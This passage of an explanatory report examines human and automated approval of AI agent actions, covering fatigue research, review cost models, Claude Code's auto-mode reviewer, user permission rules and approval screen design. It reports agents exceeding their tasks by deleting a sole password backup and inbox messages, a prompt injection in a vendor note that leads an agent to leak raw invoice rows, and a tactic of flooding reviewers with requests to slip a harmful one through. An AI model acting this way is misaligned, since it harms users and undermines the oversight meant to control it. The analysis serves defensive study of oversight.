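The researchers' explanation is that people who know they are tired put more effort into what they see as their main job. As a result, the students found the work harder at night and responded more slowly to a second task. Those whose aid had been making the repairs also had more trouble when they had to go back to working by hand.

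The experiment was small, with one wrong diagnosis per student. The students were not severely impaired, as their average time on a simple reaction test rose by only about 5%, from 293 to 309 milliseconds. They also had little else to do, and the researchers thought the extra checking might occur only when the workload is low. The experiment is evidence against assuming that a tired person will trust the machine more, but it is too limited to show that companies should prefer tired approvers.

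Other studies of sleep loss have mixed results, partly because the tasks differ so much. *Sleep, time, and space*, a review of fatigue in pilots, truck drivers and astronauts, describes nine volunteers who kept improving at a simulated robotics task for astronauts while staying awake for 28 hours. They were still learning the task, though, which could have hidden a decline. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025), people looked for undersea threats with the help of automated cues and found about 80% of them, even at one in the morning. But they also raised false alarms on 72% to 80% of the displays without a threat, so they had little skill for tiredness to reduce.

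Two findings are more worrying for a company that asks for approvals at night. *Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation*, a review, reports that tired people tend to value short-term rewards above long-term ones. For an approver at night, the short-term reward is going back to bed. Ferguson's *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis* describes a Washington State University experiment suggesting that sleep loss makes it harder to adapt to the unexpected. An approver faces a small version of this when a regular supplier appears with a new bank account. But the sleep loss in that research was extreme. Participants in the gambling task behind the review's claim had been awake for 49 hours, and 13 of the 26 participants in the Washington State experiment went 62 hours without sleep, according to *Sleep loss hinders decision making in high risk situations*.

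The Berlin students had also been up all night and had time to settle into their work. Someone whose phone has just woken her is in a different state, called sleep inertia. People are particularly bad at arithmetic and slow to react in the first fifteen minutes after waking, so we can learn little from the Berlin result about someone who approves a payment then.

### Many decisions in a row

Some people blame careless approval late in the day on decision fatigue, the idea that making decisions is tiring and so affects later ones. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) breaks the idea into three steps. Deciding hard cases takes mental effort. Prolonged effort brings fatigue and boredom, which make further effort more burdensome. People then avoid that burden by relying on shortcuts and choosing easy options.

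The first two steps are fairly uncontroversial. The third is harder to test. Most researchers have looked for it in records of ordinary work, where they also have to assume that they know which option is the easy one and that the cases people see late in the day are like those they see early.

In the best-known example, Danziger and colleagues reported in 2011 that prisoners in Israel had a better chance of parole if their cases came up early in the day or just after a food break. The researchers treated refusal as the easy option because it keeps things as they are, and they treated the order of cases as more or less random.

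Weinshall-Margel and Shapard objected to the assumption about order. If prisoners without a lawyer usually came last before a break, approvals would fall towards the break even if the judges were not tired. Glöckner objected that the effect had been overestimated. Judges' planning could create part of the pattern. If favourable rulings take longer and judges avoid starting a long case just before lunch, the last cases of a session will include more refusals. According to Andersson and colleagues, most of the debate has been about the size of the effect, and an unpublished replication found a smaller one.

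The option assumed to be easy also differs between studies. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites one study in which doctors prescribed more antibiotics as their shift went on, and another in which they prescribed more opioids for back pain by the end of the day. The supposedly easy answer in both was yes, whereas in the parole study it was no. Andersson and colleagues complain that researchers can seldom say in advance which way fatigue should push a decision, but find it easy to explain the result afterwards. An approval gate has the same problem. Clicking yes is easiest if the agent keeps asking, but ignoring the request is easiest if unanswered requests expire. Decision fatigue could therefore make an approver permit too much or hold up too much.

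Some studies do measure accuracy. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* describes an analysis of 605,835 earnings forecasts, in which financial analysts were less accurate on days when they issued many. But companies may also be harder to predict on those days.

Andersson and colleagues tried to avoid these problems with records from a Swedish medical advice line, where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs care. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis before getting access to the data, which covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses. Their main test used calls from 13:00 to 17:00 on weekdays, when the morning and afternoon shifts overlap. By then, nurses on the morning shift had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked for about half an hour and taken four. Both groups received calls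 from the same pool of patients in an essentially random order.

If decision fatigue were at work, the tired nurses should have given higher urgency ratings, as the cautious choice, and fallen back more often on the rating they usually gave for that kind of complaint. Their ratings were 0.07 points higher on a five-point scale. The odds that they chose their usual rating were 1.07 times those of the fresh nurses, with a plausible range of 0.94 to 1.20. For a nurse who chose it half the time when fresh, that would be an increase to about 52%, or about 55% at the top of the range. A second test compared calls just before and just after a break, and the small differences were the opposite of what decision fatigue predicts.

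Andersson and colleagues calculate that their data are at least 22 times as likely if fatigue has no effect as if it has the predicted effect. That ratio overstates the case for no effect because their calculation allowed for very large effects, and allowing for larger effects makes a small result favor no effect more strongly. The estimates themselves are more informative. They rule out a large shift in this setting, but not a small one.

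In the same records, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning and 21.1% at around midnight. Different patients call at midnight, and other clinics are closed, so the conventional method of comparing decisions only by time of day could easily make this rise look like decision fatigue.

It is still plausible that hard decisions tire people and that some people take shortcuts late in the day, but it looks doubtful that a normal working day greatly changes skilled decisions. The Swedish test is a limited guide to approval gates, though. It compared ratings but didn't measure whether they were correct. The nurses also had software to guide them through the symptoms, and they handled about four calls an hour, each of which began with a person describing a problem. Clicking through fifty nearly identical prompts before lunch is faster and more monotonous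 work.

### Approving in the middle of other work

An approver usually has something else to do, which is why she uses an agent. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent's user must pursue her own goal and supervise the agent at the same time. They also cite research suggesting that people don't easily switch from quick, habitual thinking to slow, deliberate thinking in the middle of a task.

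The phone call in Mackworth's experiment revived observers by interrupting a dull watch. But an approval request may interrupt someone who is busy writing a contract, and answering it quickly lets her get back to work.

In the Berlin experiment, the students also had to click an icon as soon as it appeared, roughly twice a minute. At night they became slower at this as the session went on, but they kept checking the aid's diagnoses carefully. This fits the theory of compensatory control, that people under strain keep up their performance on the task they consider most important and do worse on the others. For the students, checking the aid was part of the main task. For someone in the middle of other work, an approval request is more like a side task, as the icon was. If the theory applies, tiredness could make that person check requests less, unlike the students. The Berlin experiment did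 not test this inference, because nobody in it had to judge the aid as a side task.

*The effects of sleep loss on young drivers' performance*, a systematic review, describes a more direct test of doing two things at once. Twenty-six people aged 18 to 26 drove in a simulator, some after only three or five hours of sleep. Adding a subtraction task made the sleep-deprived drivers wander more within their lane, with an effect size of 0.79. Unlike reviewing a payment request, steering needs constant correction, so this figure can't be used to estimate how many frauds a reviewer would miss.

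The effect of having one person supervise several agents is also unclear. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment by Jerison in which people watched three displays at once and their performance declined from the first signal. In experiments by Adams and others, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for hours with little or no decline, but they missed many signals throughout. A supervisor of six agents may therefore miss many problems all afternoon, even if their performance doesn't decline.

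### Rules for reviewing hours

These studies support some common-sense rules better than others. The grades below show how well the evidence supports each rule for approving an agent's actions. Strong evidence from studies of people watching radar therefore counts for less when an approver can take as long as she likes over a request.

| Rule | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Take a break after 20 to 30 minutes of continuous review | Many laboratory experiments on watching for brief signals | Strong for live watching, moderate for a queue |
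| Limit the total hours of review in a day | Less accurate forecasts on busy days, but almost no change in nurses' ratings after 6.5 hours | Weak, and no basis for a particular number |
| Allow no high-risk approval at the end of a night shift or just after waking | Mixed results on sleep loss, and clearer ones on the first minutes after waking | Moderate after waking, weak for the night shift |
| Set aside time for review, with no other work | Slower second tasks in Berlin and worse steering in the simulator | Moderate, but indirect |
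| Let the approver say "not now" without penalty | No direct test in these studies | Reasoning only |

The break need not take much time. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks for people who oversee agents, although they offer no new measurements. A company that wants a daily limit will have to set its own by checking how well its approvers do at different hours.

The ban at the end of a night shift is a precaution. The Berlin result suggests that a night worker who must approve something dangerous may check it carefully, provided that checking is her main task and she can see the evidence. But most requests can wait a few hours, and the company gains little by having someone who may be tired approve them sooner.

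Under consent, a "Not now" button can leave the request on hold until a set time or pass it to a less tired colleague. Under veto, it must also stop the countdown, or the action will go ahead while the approver thinks she has postponed it. The company shouldn't count postponements against her. Mitchell and colleagues propose removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, and a target for answering requests within ten minutes would be one of those. The button can't replace fixed limits, because it won't help people who don't notice how tired they are.

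### The owner at 2 a.m. and at 9 a.m.

Suppose the owner has left her phone's sound on and the payment request wakes her at 02:40. She has had little sleep, her thinking is at its worst in the first few minutes after waking, and tapping yes is the quickest way back to sleep. The supplier's office is closed, so even if she were wide awake and suspicious, she couldn't phone to ask about the new account.

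Supphypothetically that 1 in 100 such changes of account is fraudulent, and that a phone call would raise her chance of catching the fraud from 50% to 90%. By this rough calculation, waiting saves an average of 0.01 × 0.4 × €6,400, or about €26. The invoice isn't due until later in the week, so a few hours' delay costs her almost nothing. Waiting to approve the repaired checkout could cost more, because the shop may lose orders all night. If she is still up at 2 a.m. and can test the repair properly, the evidence on sleep loss is no reason for her to wait. If the request has woken her, she should wait at least 15 minutes before deciding.

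By 9 a.m. she has slept and reached her desk. The daytime students in Berlin were rested too, yet seven out of 16 accepted a wrong diagnosis they could have checked. She also has new customer email, and perhaps a courier at the door. Her four requests might take fifteen minutes in one sitting, and she needs that time free of other work. The vigilance decrement is not much of a concern, because each request stays on the screen until she answers it. If a customer rings while she is comparing the account numbers, she can press "not now" and finish the call. The payment will still be on hold at 9:30, when she can ring the supplier.

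## Which actions should wait for a person

The owner of the coffee-parts shop had four approval requests to answer in the morning. Overnight, her agent had also read files, edited code and replied to routine email without asking her. She could have required approval for every action or for none. Whether an action should wait for her depends on how much harm her review is likely to prevent and how much work and delay it adds.

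### What a gate is worth

Suppose an agent proposes an action that has a chance *p* of causing a loss *H*. If the action runs without review, the expected loss is *pH*. An approver with detection rate *d* prevents *pdH* of that on average. In return, the company pays for her time (*r*) and for the delay (*w*). She also refuses some harmless requests, at the false refusal rate *f*, and each of those refusals costs the company an amount *F*, such as the price of redoing the work. Asking her is worthwhile when

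*p* × *d* × *H* > *r* + *w* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *F*.

An action with a 0.1% chance of causing a $50,000 loss has an expected loss of $50. An approver who detects 80% of harmful requests reduces that expected loss by $40, while one who detects 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, reduces it by $6.80. Before costs, the approval step is worth about a sixth as much with the second approver.

The difference is larger after costs. The prices below are invented, but eight seconds is a realistic time for a quick decision. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that people took about 142 seconds to decide on 18 requests, or about eight seconds each.

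| | Careful approver | Careless approver |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 80% | 13.6% |
| Expected loss prevented | $40.00 | $6.80 |
| Review time at $60 an hour | $2.00 (two minutes) | $0.13 (eight seconds) |
| Delay | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| False refusals at $40 each | $2.00 (5% of harmless requests) | $1.20 (3% of harmless requests) |
| Net gain per request | $31.00 | $0.47 |

If the delay cost a dollar more, asking the careless approver would lose money. At the prices in the table, asking the careful approver saves money when the chance of harm is above about 1 in 4,400, and asking the careless one does when it is above about 1 in 1,070.

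A company will seldom know *p* to within a factor of ten, so the rule is more useful for ranking actions than for deciding close cases. The rule also assumes that a refusal prevents the loss, so the gate is worth less if the agent can get the same result another way.

Published rules tend to leave out the detection rate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares the expected harm from an unreviewed action with the cost of reviewing it. If errors don't spread from one action to the next, the company should review every action when the harm is larger than the cost and none when it is smaller. By that test, $50 of expected harm would justify a $9 review even if the approver prevented only $6.80 of it. If errors do spread, because later actions build on earlier ones that nobody checked, it can be best to review only some actions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026)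 has a simpler test. The agent asks a person when its chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds its spending limit. This test is easy to apply, but its result is the same whether or not the approver reads the requests.

The effect of a delay is also harder to estimate than it appears from the table, because one request can hold up others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, who answers at most one question at a time. The model applies separate penalties for interrupting her, for the time she spends answering and for each period in which a task remains unfinished. Which question she should answer first depends on all the questions waiting, so an agent can't work out its priority from its own task alone. In simulated cases, a policy that took account of how pairs of tasks delay each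 other had an average total penalty 18% to 31% lower than three common rules for when to ask.

Wang and colleagues also found that an agent with other work to do can benefit from asking early, because it can keep working while it waits. The overnight agent could have opened the invoices first and asked about the new account number at 11 p.m., before the owner went to bed. But their model covers questions about missing information rather than permission, and it assumes that the person always answers correctly.

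### When one more request weakens the rest

So far we have treated *d* as a fixed number. If each extra request makes the approver a little less careful, the downside of asking includes the harmful actions she then misses in other requests.

Suppose a reviewer gets 20 requests a day, each with an expected loss of $50, and detects 80% of the harmful ones. Her company considers sending her one more, with an expected loss of $1. If the extra request lowers her detection rate by half a percentage point, she prevents about 80 cents of loss on the new action but $5 less on the other 20. The company should let the new action run without her approval, even if her time costs nothing.

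Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a simulation around this idea. After a reviewer has handled ℓ requests, the chance that they catch a dangerous one is

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*)),

where *C* is the reviewer's capacity. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches everything in the first 25 requests. Reliability then falls by two percentage points per request, reaching 50% after 50 requests and a floor of 20% after 65.

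Turan ran the model on 125 actions by coding agents. Fixed rules and an AI model had together given each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and every action that scored at or above a chosen threshold went to the simulated reviewer. The fewest dangerous actions ran at an intermediate threshold, because a higher one let more of them skip review and a lower one overloaded the reviewer, who then approved more of them.

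| Capacity *C* | Best share of actions to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions that run at that share | Dangerous actions that run if the reviewer gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This table uses no human data. Turan chose the shape of the decline, its speed and its floor, and acknowledges that the peak in safety follows directly from those assumptions. Turan also decided which actions to label dangerous. To see how contestable those labels were, Turan had an AI model label the same actions in the role of three different reviewers. As the "pragmatic" reviewer, the model labeled 87 of the actions safe, and as the "cautious" one, only 45.

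The percentages are a poor guide to real work because two thirds of the actions counted as dangerous, whereas harmful requests are normally rare. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, while Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. The useful part is the argument that sending every action to a person isn't necessarily the safest policy. How far a company should limit what it sends to its own approvers depends on how quickly they get worse at reviewing, which it would have to measure.

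The same model implies that an attacker who can make an agent send many harmless requests can wear the reviewer out and then slip in a harmful one. In Turan's simulation, a policy that asked about few routine actions withstood much more of this flooding than one that asked about most of them, but enough requests defeated both. This result also depends on the assumption that reviewers become less reliable as they handle more requests.

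### Sorting actions into classes

Companies sort actions into classes and rarely estimate a probability and a loss for each one. Typically, actions that are easy to reverse run immediately, an automated reviewer checks a middle group, and a few go to a person.

Some systems use only two classes: actions the agent may take freely and actions that need approval. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes agents that help scientists run large computations. At the "approve" level, the agent can read logs and documentation and edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking. It must ask before it writes anywhere else in the user's home directory or submits a computation. The restriction on writing elsewhere protects the approval rules themselves, because an agent that could freely rewrite its own configuration might change which actions need permission.

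Sorting actions by type takes little effort, but the same type can be harmless in one case and disastrous in another. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tested agents on a request to clean up a folder of five files. Some were rubbish, some belonged to the project, and one was an old-looking backup that held the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A cautious agent would have deleted the rubbish and asked about the rest, but Claude Code, running on Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files.

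A rule that allows deletions inside the project folder would have permitted this one. People often justify such rules on the grounds that version control keeps old copies of files, but developers usually keep passwords out of version control for security. A deletion is therefore reversible only if a copy of that particular file exists.

### An automated reviewer in the middle

Claude Code's auto mode uses all three classes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a first tier that runs without review. It covers actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, and actions the user has already allowed by rule. The second tier, changes to files inside the project, also runs without review because users can inspect them later through version control. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to the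 automated reviewer.

The reviewer works in two stages. First, a model gives a quick yes or no without reasoning. Anthropic tuned this stage to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides. A blocked agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After repeated blocks, the software prompts the user.

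The reviewer sees what the user wrote and what the agent proposes to do. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. It also removes the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, because attackers can hide instructions there. Anthropic concedes that, as a result, the reviewer may not be able to tell where the agent got a particular value. In the coffee-parts shop, such a reviewer would see the instruction to pay this week's invoices and a payment to a certain account, but not that the account number came from yesterday's email.

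Anthropic measured the reviewer on three sets of actions.

| | Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 real ones | Unauthorised actions missed, of 52 real ones | Data leaks missed, of 1,000 synthetic attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent might respond with a force push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The reviewer would classify the force push as destructive but treat the request to clean up as permission for it.

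The 17% is based on only about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate for similar cases could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed, and those may be harder for a model to detect too.

These rates are for a reviewer that ran on Sonnet 4.6. Later, the AI safety company Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public, and its miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, the default reviewer is now Claude Sonnet 5, and interactive terminal sessions start in auto mode on every plan.

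### Ten thousand actions a day

Suppose a company's agents send 10,000 actions a day to such a reviewer, and 10 of them are harmful. The reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and misses 17% of harmful ones, so each day it blocks about 40 harmless actions and 8.3 harmful ones. The other 1.7 harmful actions run, or about 12 a week. If only one action in 10,000 were harmful, the reviewer would still block about 40 harmless actions a day, but a harmful action would run only about once every six days.

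The first stage alone would block about 850 harmless actions a day. Adding the second stage prevents about 810 of those blocks but lets through about one more harmful action a day. That looks like a bad trade if each harmful action costs thousands of dollars, but users would switch the reviewer off if it blocked 850 harmless actions a day.

Reviewing all 10,000 actions at eight seconds each would take a person 22 hours. If that person caught 13.6% of the harmful ones, they would let through 8 or 9 of the 10.

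Another possibility is to show a person only the 48 or so actions that the reviewer blocks. About one in six of these is harmful, compared with one in a thousand before, so the approver has a reason to read them. Reading them at two minutes each would take just over an hour and a half a day. However, people often overrule correct blocks.

### Letting users write the rules

A standing rule settles a whole class of actions in advance, so it doesn't depend on how attentive anyone is later. It is also firmer than an instruction given in conversation. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting" and then watched it delete messages from her inbox. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's reviewer treats an instruction such as "don't push" as a reason to block, but it looks for that instruction in the conversation each time. The instruction can disappear if the software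 condenses a long conversation, while a written rule to deny the action stays in force.

Yan tested how well people without a software background use such rules. In the preregistered experiment, 113 participants (after exclusions) supervised a scripted assistant through one simulated day of trip preparation. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond those tasks, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages.

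One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, an AI model let eight actions run and passed the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The third group first set a standing rule of allow, ask or never for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Actions outside the four categories ran automatically.

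| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach stopped | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests each person saw | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach requests approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote their own rules stopped the least overreach. After adjustment, they stopped 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also stopped 14.5 points less than the automated-review group, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They saw fewer requests than the people who approved every action, but did not reliably take less time overall. All three groups reported a strong sense of control.

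Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules (81%), leaving the decision until a case came up, and "never" for only 16. Under the "ask" rules, they had to decide on 199 cases of overreach and approved 133. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, so of the 148 cases that ran, a person had approved 90% at the time.

It's less clear why this group approved more of what it saw. Part of the reason could be that people who disliked an action had already set a "never" rule, which removed their refusals from the count. That can't fully explain it, because 60% of all overreaching actions ran in this group, even counting those blocked automatically, compared with 40% among people who reviewed every action. Perhaps setting rules made people feel that the assistant was already under control, but the experiment didn't test that.

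Participants also changed their minds. Before the task, Yan had asked them about similar actions in the abstract, and they had answered "never" to some. When 56 cases of overreach that matched those answers were later presented as requests, participants approved 24. Someone who objects in principle to an assistant reading private messages may agree when the request comes with a plausible purpose.

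A firmer rule would have helped in one category, reading private information. Both actions in it were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without stopping anything the tasks required. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never". If all 35 had, 36 fewer cases of overreach would have run, and the group would have stopped 54% of all overreach, about as much as the automated-review group. In the other categories, a single rule had to cover both wanted and unwanted actions, so "never spend money" would have stopped the insurance but also the ride to the airport.

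Yan suggests narrower rules based on a user's past approvals. If a user repeatedly approves messages to the same recipient, the software could offer to allow those messages automatically and keep asking about new recipients.

These results warrant caution. Yan added participants to the standing-rules group after the first round of random assignment, although the original random sample gave a similar result. No participant had real money or messages at stake. Overreach also isn't always harmful. Between 84% and 100% of each group's requests to call the airport and confirm the flight were approved, and many people would welcome such a call.

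The model in the automated-review group could only permit an action or pass it to a person, so the experiment didn't test Claude Code's auto mode. If the model had blocked the ten actions it passed on, it would have stopped all seven cases of overreach, along with three actions the user needed. Instead, people reviewed those actions and approved 46% of the overreach. A company that lets a person decide on actions its automated reviewer blocks should expect to lose some of the protection in the same way.

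### How permissions widen

Users tend to make permission rules broader over time. A permission prompt annoys them immediately, one click on "don't ask again" removes it, and they are unlikely to notice any downside to losing it. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have either clicked that option for shell commands or used the mode that skips permission checks. In June 2026, about half of active command-line users had a rule allowing some shell commands, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

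Many of these rules are broader than they appear. Anthropic reports that 5% of them allow any shell command. Another 43% allow any command that starts a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad, since a Python program can delete files or send passwords to a stranger. A user who approves a Python test and clicks "don't ask again" may think she has allowed only tests, when the rule could allow any Python program.

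Broad rules also weaken an automated reviewer, because Claude Code applies the user's rules first and the reviewer would never see a command they allow. Auto mode therefore suspends rules that allow arbitrary code to run, but keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a particular test command. It restores the broad rules when the user leaves auto mode, so someone who switches to manual approval to be careful may have less protection than they expect.

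A company could give every new rule an expiry date, so that users have to renew permissions they still need. The sources on Claude Code contain no evidence on how well that would work, and renewals could become another prompt that people accept without reading. Offering a narrow rule as the default seems safer, because a careless click then allows less.

### The few actions that should still wait

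When an automated reviewer checks actions first, the better it is, the larger the possible loss has to be before a person should look as well. Suppose an action has a 0.1% chance of causing a $50,000 loss. A reviewer that misses 17% of harmful actions reduces the expected loss from $50 to $8.50. A careful approver who catches 80% of what the reviewer misses would prevent just under $7 of that, which is less than the $9 it costs to ask her. If the possible loss were $500,000 at the same probability, she would prevent $68.

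This assumes that she would catch dangerous requests that the reviewer missed as often as she catches others. The testers in Anthropic's experiment did worse on these, refusing only six (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the reviewer allowed. Requiring approval from both the reviewer and a tester would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The case for having a person approve high-stakes changes therefore depends on that person doing better than the testers did. There is some reason to expect this, because the reviewer's most common mistake was misjudging what the user had agreed to, and the user knows that better than any model. The testers lacked this advantage because they were working on someone else's project. Claude Code users also reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Plans concern what users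 want done, and users seem to read them. But users may also just have more opinions about plans, so the rejection rate doesn't show that they catch more harm.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes Anthropic customers who keep some decisions for themselves. An engineer at the payroll software company Gusto leaves auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health has set it not to approve messages to other people. Before auto mode existed, an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, built his own reviewer, which approved about 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person. These are selected accounts on the website of Anthropic, which sells the product, but they are consistent with the company's own advice on high-stakes changes.

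The owner of the coffee-parts shop could reduce her four requests to two. If the agent keeps the old checkout code ready to restore, a bad repair loses her only a few orders, so the new code can go live without her approval once it passes an automated review and a set of tests. If the agent backs up the old customer records before deleting them, she can restore them. She can't take back an email that gives 300 customers an apology and a discount code, so she should read it herself before the agent sends it.

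Whether the €6,400 payment should wait for her approval depends on the account it goes to. If 1 in 100 changes of account is fraudulent and she catches 90% of the frauds by phoning the supplier, holding the payment saves her about €58 on average. For an account she has used for years, the chance of fraud might be 1 in 10,000, and the same check would save 58 cents. If she had to approve every payment, most of them would be to known accounts. She could instead allow payments to known accounts up to a limit and require approval whenever the account is new, which ordinary software can detect by comparing account numbers.

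## What an approval request has to show

After sorting her agent's actions, the coffee-parts owner has two requests to answer in the morning. One is for the apology email, which she can read in full before it goes out. The other is for the €6,400 payment to a new account, which is harder to judge because the risky step came earlier, when the agent copied the account number from an email. If the request leaves that step out, she has little reason to phone the supplier.

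### Commands that hide their effects

An approver can read a request carefully and still not know what approving it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks like routine setup but runs whatever code `setup.py` contains. A long command can be just as hard to understand. In another example from the paper, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file. Codex requested permission to run a line of code that checked whether the file existed, made the change and then searched the file for the old and new words. The user had to decode all this to learn that the command would make the change they had asked for.

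Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of AI agents misusing files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described attacks or flaws that could cause it. Uninformative approval requests contributed to the problem in 31 reports (11%). In 80 (28%), the user had let the agent act without asking, and some reports belong to both groups. People write such reports only when they notice a problem, so these figures don't measure how often ordinary requests are uninformative. Zhong and colleagues argue that frequent, uninformative requests drive people to allow everything, so the 11% may be too low.

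For changes to files, a system called YoloFS runs the agent's command first and keeps the changes apart from the real files until the user accepts them. The user reads a list of files that the agent has modified, deleted or renamed, and doesn't have to predict the effects from a command. In eight of 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. But nobody can hold back a payment or an email after it has gone out, so a person has to judge those in advance.

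### Local and cumulative violations

A request can also be easy to read and still not show that the action would break the user's instructions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, but sending the file would give the auditor the raw rows that the user meant to withhold.

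Hossain and colleagues call a violation cumulative if a person can recognise it only by relating the proposed action to earlier steps. A local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, is evident from the action and its details. Displaying the recipient in large type would help an approver catch that transfer, but not an attachment that can be recognised as forbidden only from earlier steps.

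To reveal a cumulative violation, the software has to keep track of what each file came from. In the system that Hossain and colleagues built, a monitor records what the agent actually does and ignores the agent's own description. When the agent writes a file *z′* after reading inputs *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the monitor gives the new file the combined ancestry *L* of all the inputs:

*L*(*z′*) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ).

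`report.csv` therefore keeps its link to the raw invoice rows even if the agent renames it. A legitimate file of totals would also come from those rows, so the monitor also has to check how the agent made the file. It then classifies the proposed action as allowed, a violation or unknown. It uses "unknown" when its records are incomplete, so that it doesn't treat an action as safe just because evidence is missing.

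### Four approval screens

Hossain and colleagues tested how much seeing this history helps an approver. They recruited 80 volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, six of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions.

| Screen | What it showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
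| Plain prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | The description and the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | The exact action, the user's original restriction and all earlier steps in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Consequence summary | The same facts as the log, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

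For the invoice file, the summary stated that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" and that sending it would transfer it to the auditor, but didn't label this a violation. The participant had to compare the statement with the restriction, which appeared word for word on the screen, and could open the records behind the statement.

People given more information were better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. They approved fewer harmful requests but also refused more harmless ones, which greater suspicion alone could explain. The sensitivity measure *d′* shows how well people tell the two kinds of request apart, separately from how readily they refuse. Calculated from each group's pooled answers, it rises from about 1.3 with the plain prompt to 1.6 with the log and 1.8 with the summary.

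Most of the improvement came from giving participants the relevant facts. The plain prompt and the exact-action screen left out the user's restriction, so participants who saw them had to judge without it. An owner who wrote the restriction herself may remember it, in which case the fuller screens would help her less than they helped the participants.

It is uncertain whether the summary is any better than the log. People approved 29 of 120 harmful requests with the summary and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, the gap was 7.9 percentage points in favour of the summary, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points in its favour to 3.8 points against it. The sample was small, and Hossain and colleagues had not preregistered their analysis. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved seven of 30 harmful requests with each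 screen. A one-sentence summary may be too short to explain such a chain.

Half of the requests in this experiment were harmful, a far higher share than an approver would see at work. If the same rates held where only 2 requests in 1,000 are harmful, replacing the plain prompt with the summary would stop, on average, fewer than one additional harmful request per 1,000. It would also lead people to refuse about 58 more harmless ones and add nearly five hours of reading. People would probably refuse less when harm is rare, so the increase in refusals may be smaller. Still, the calculation is a reason to reserve the summary for requests with a lot at stake. For the coffee-parts owner's two requests, the extra reading would take about half a minute.

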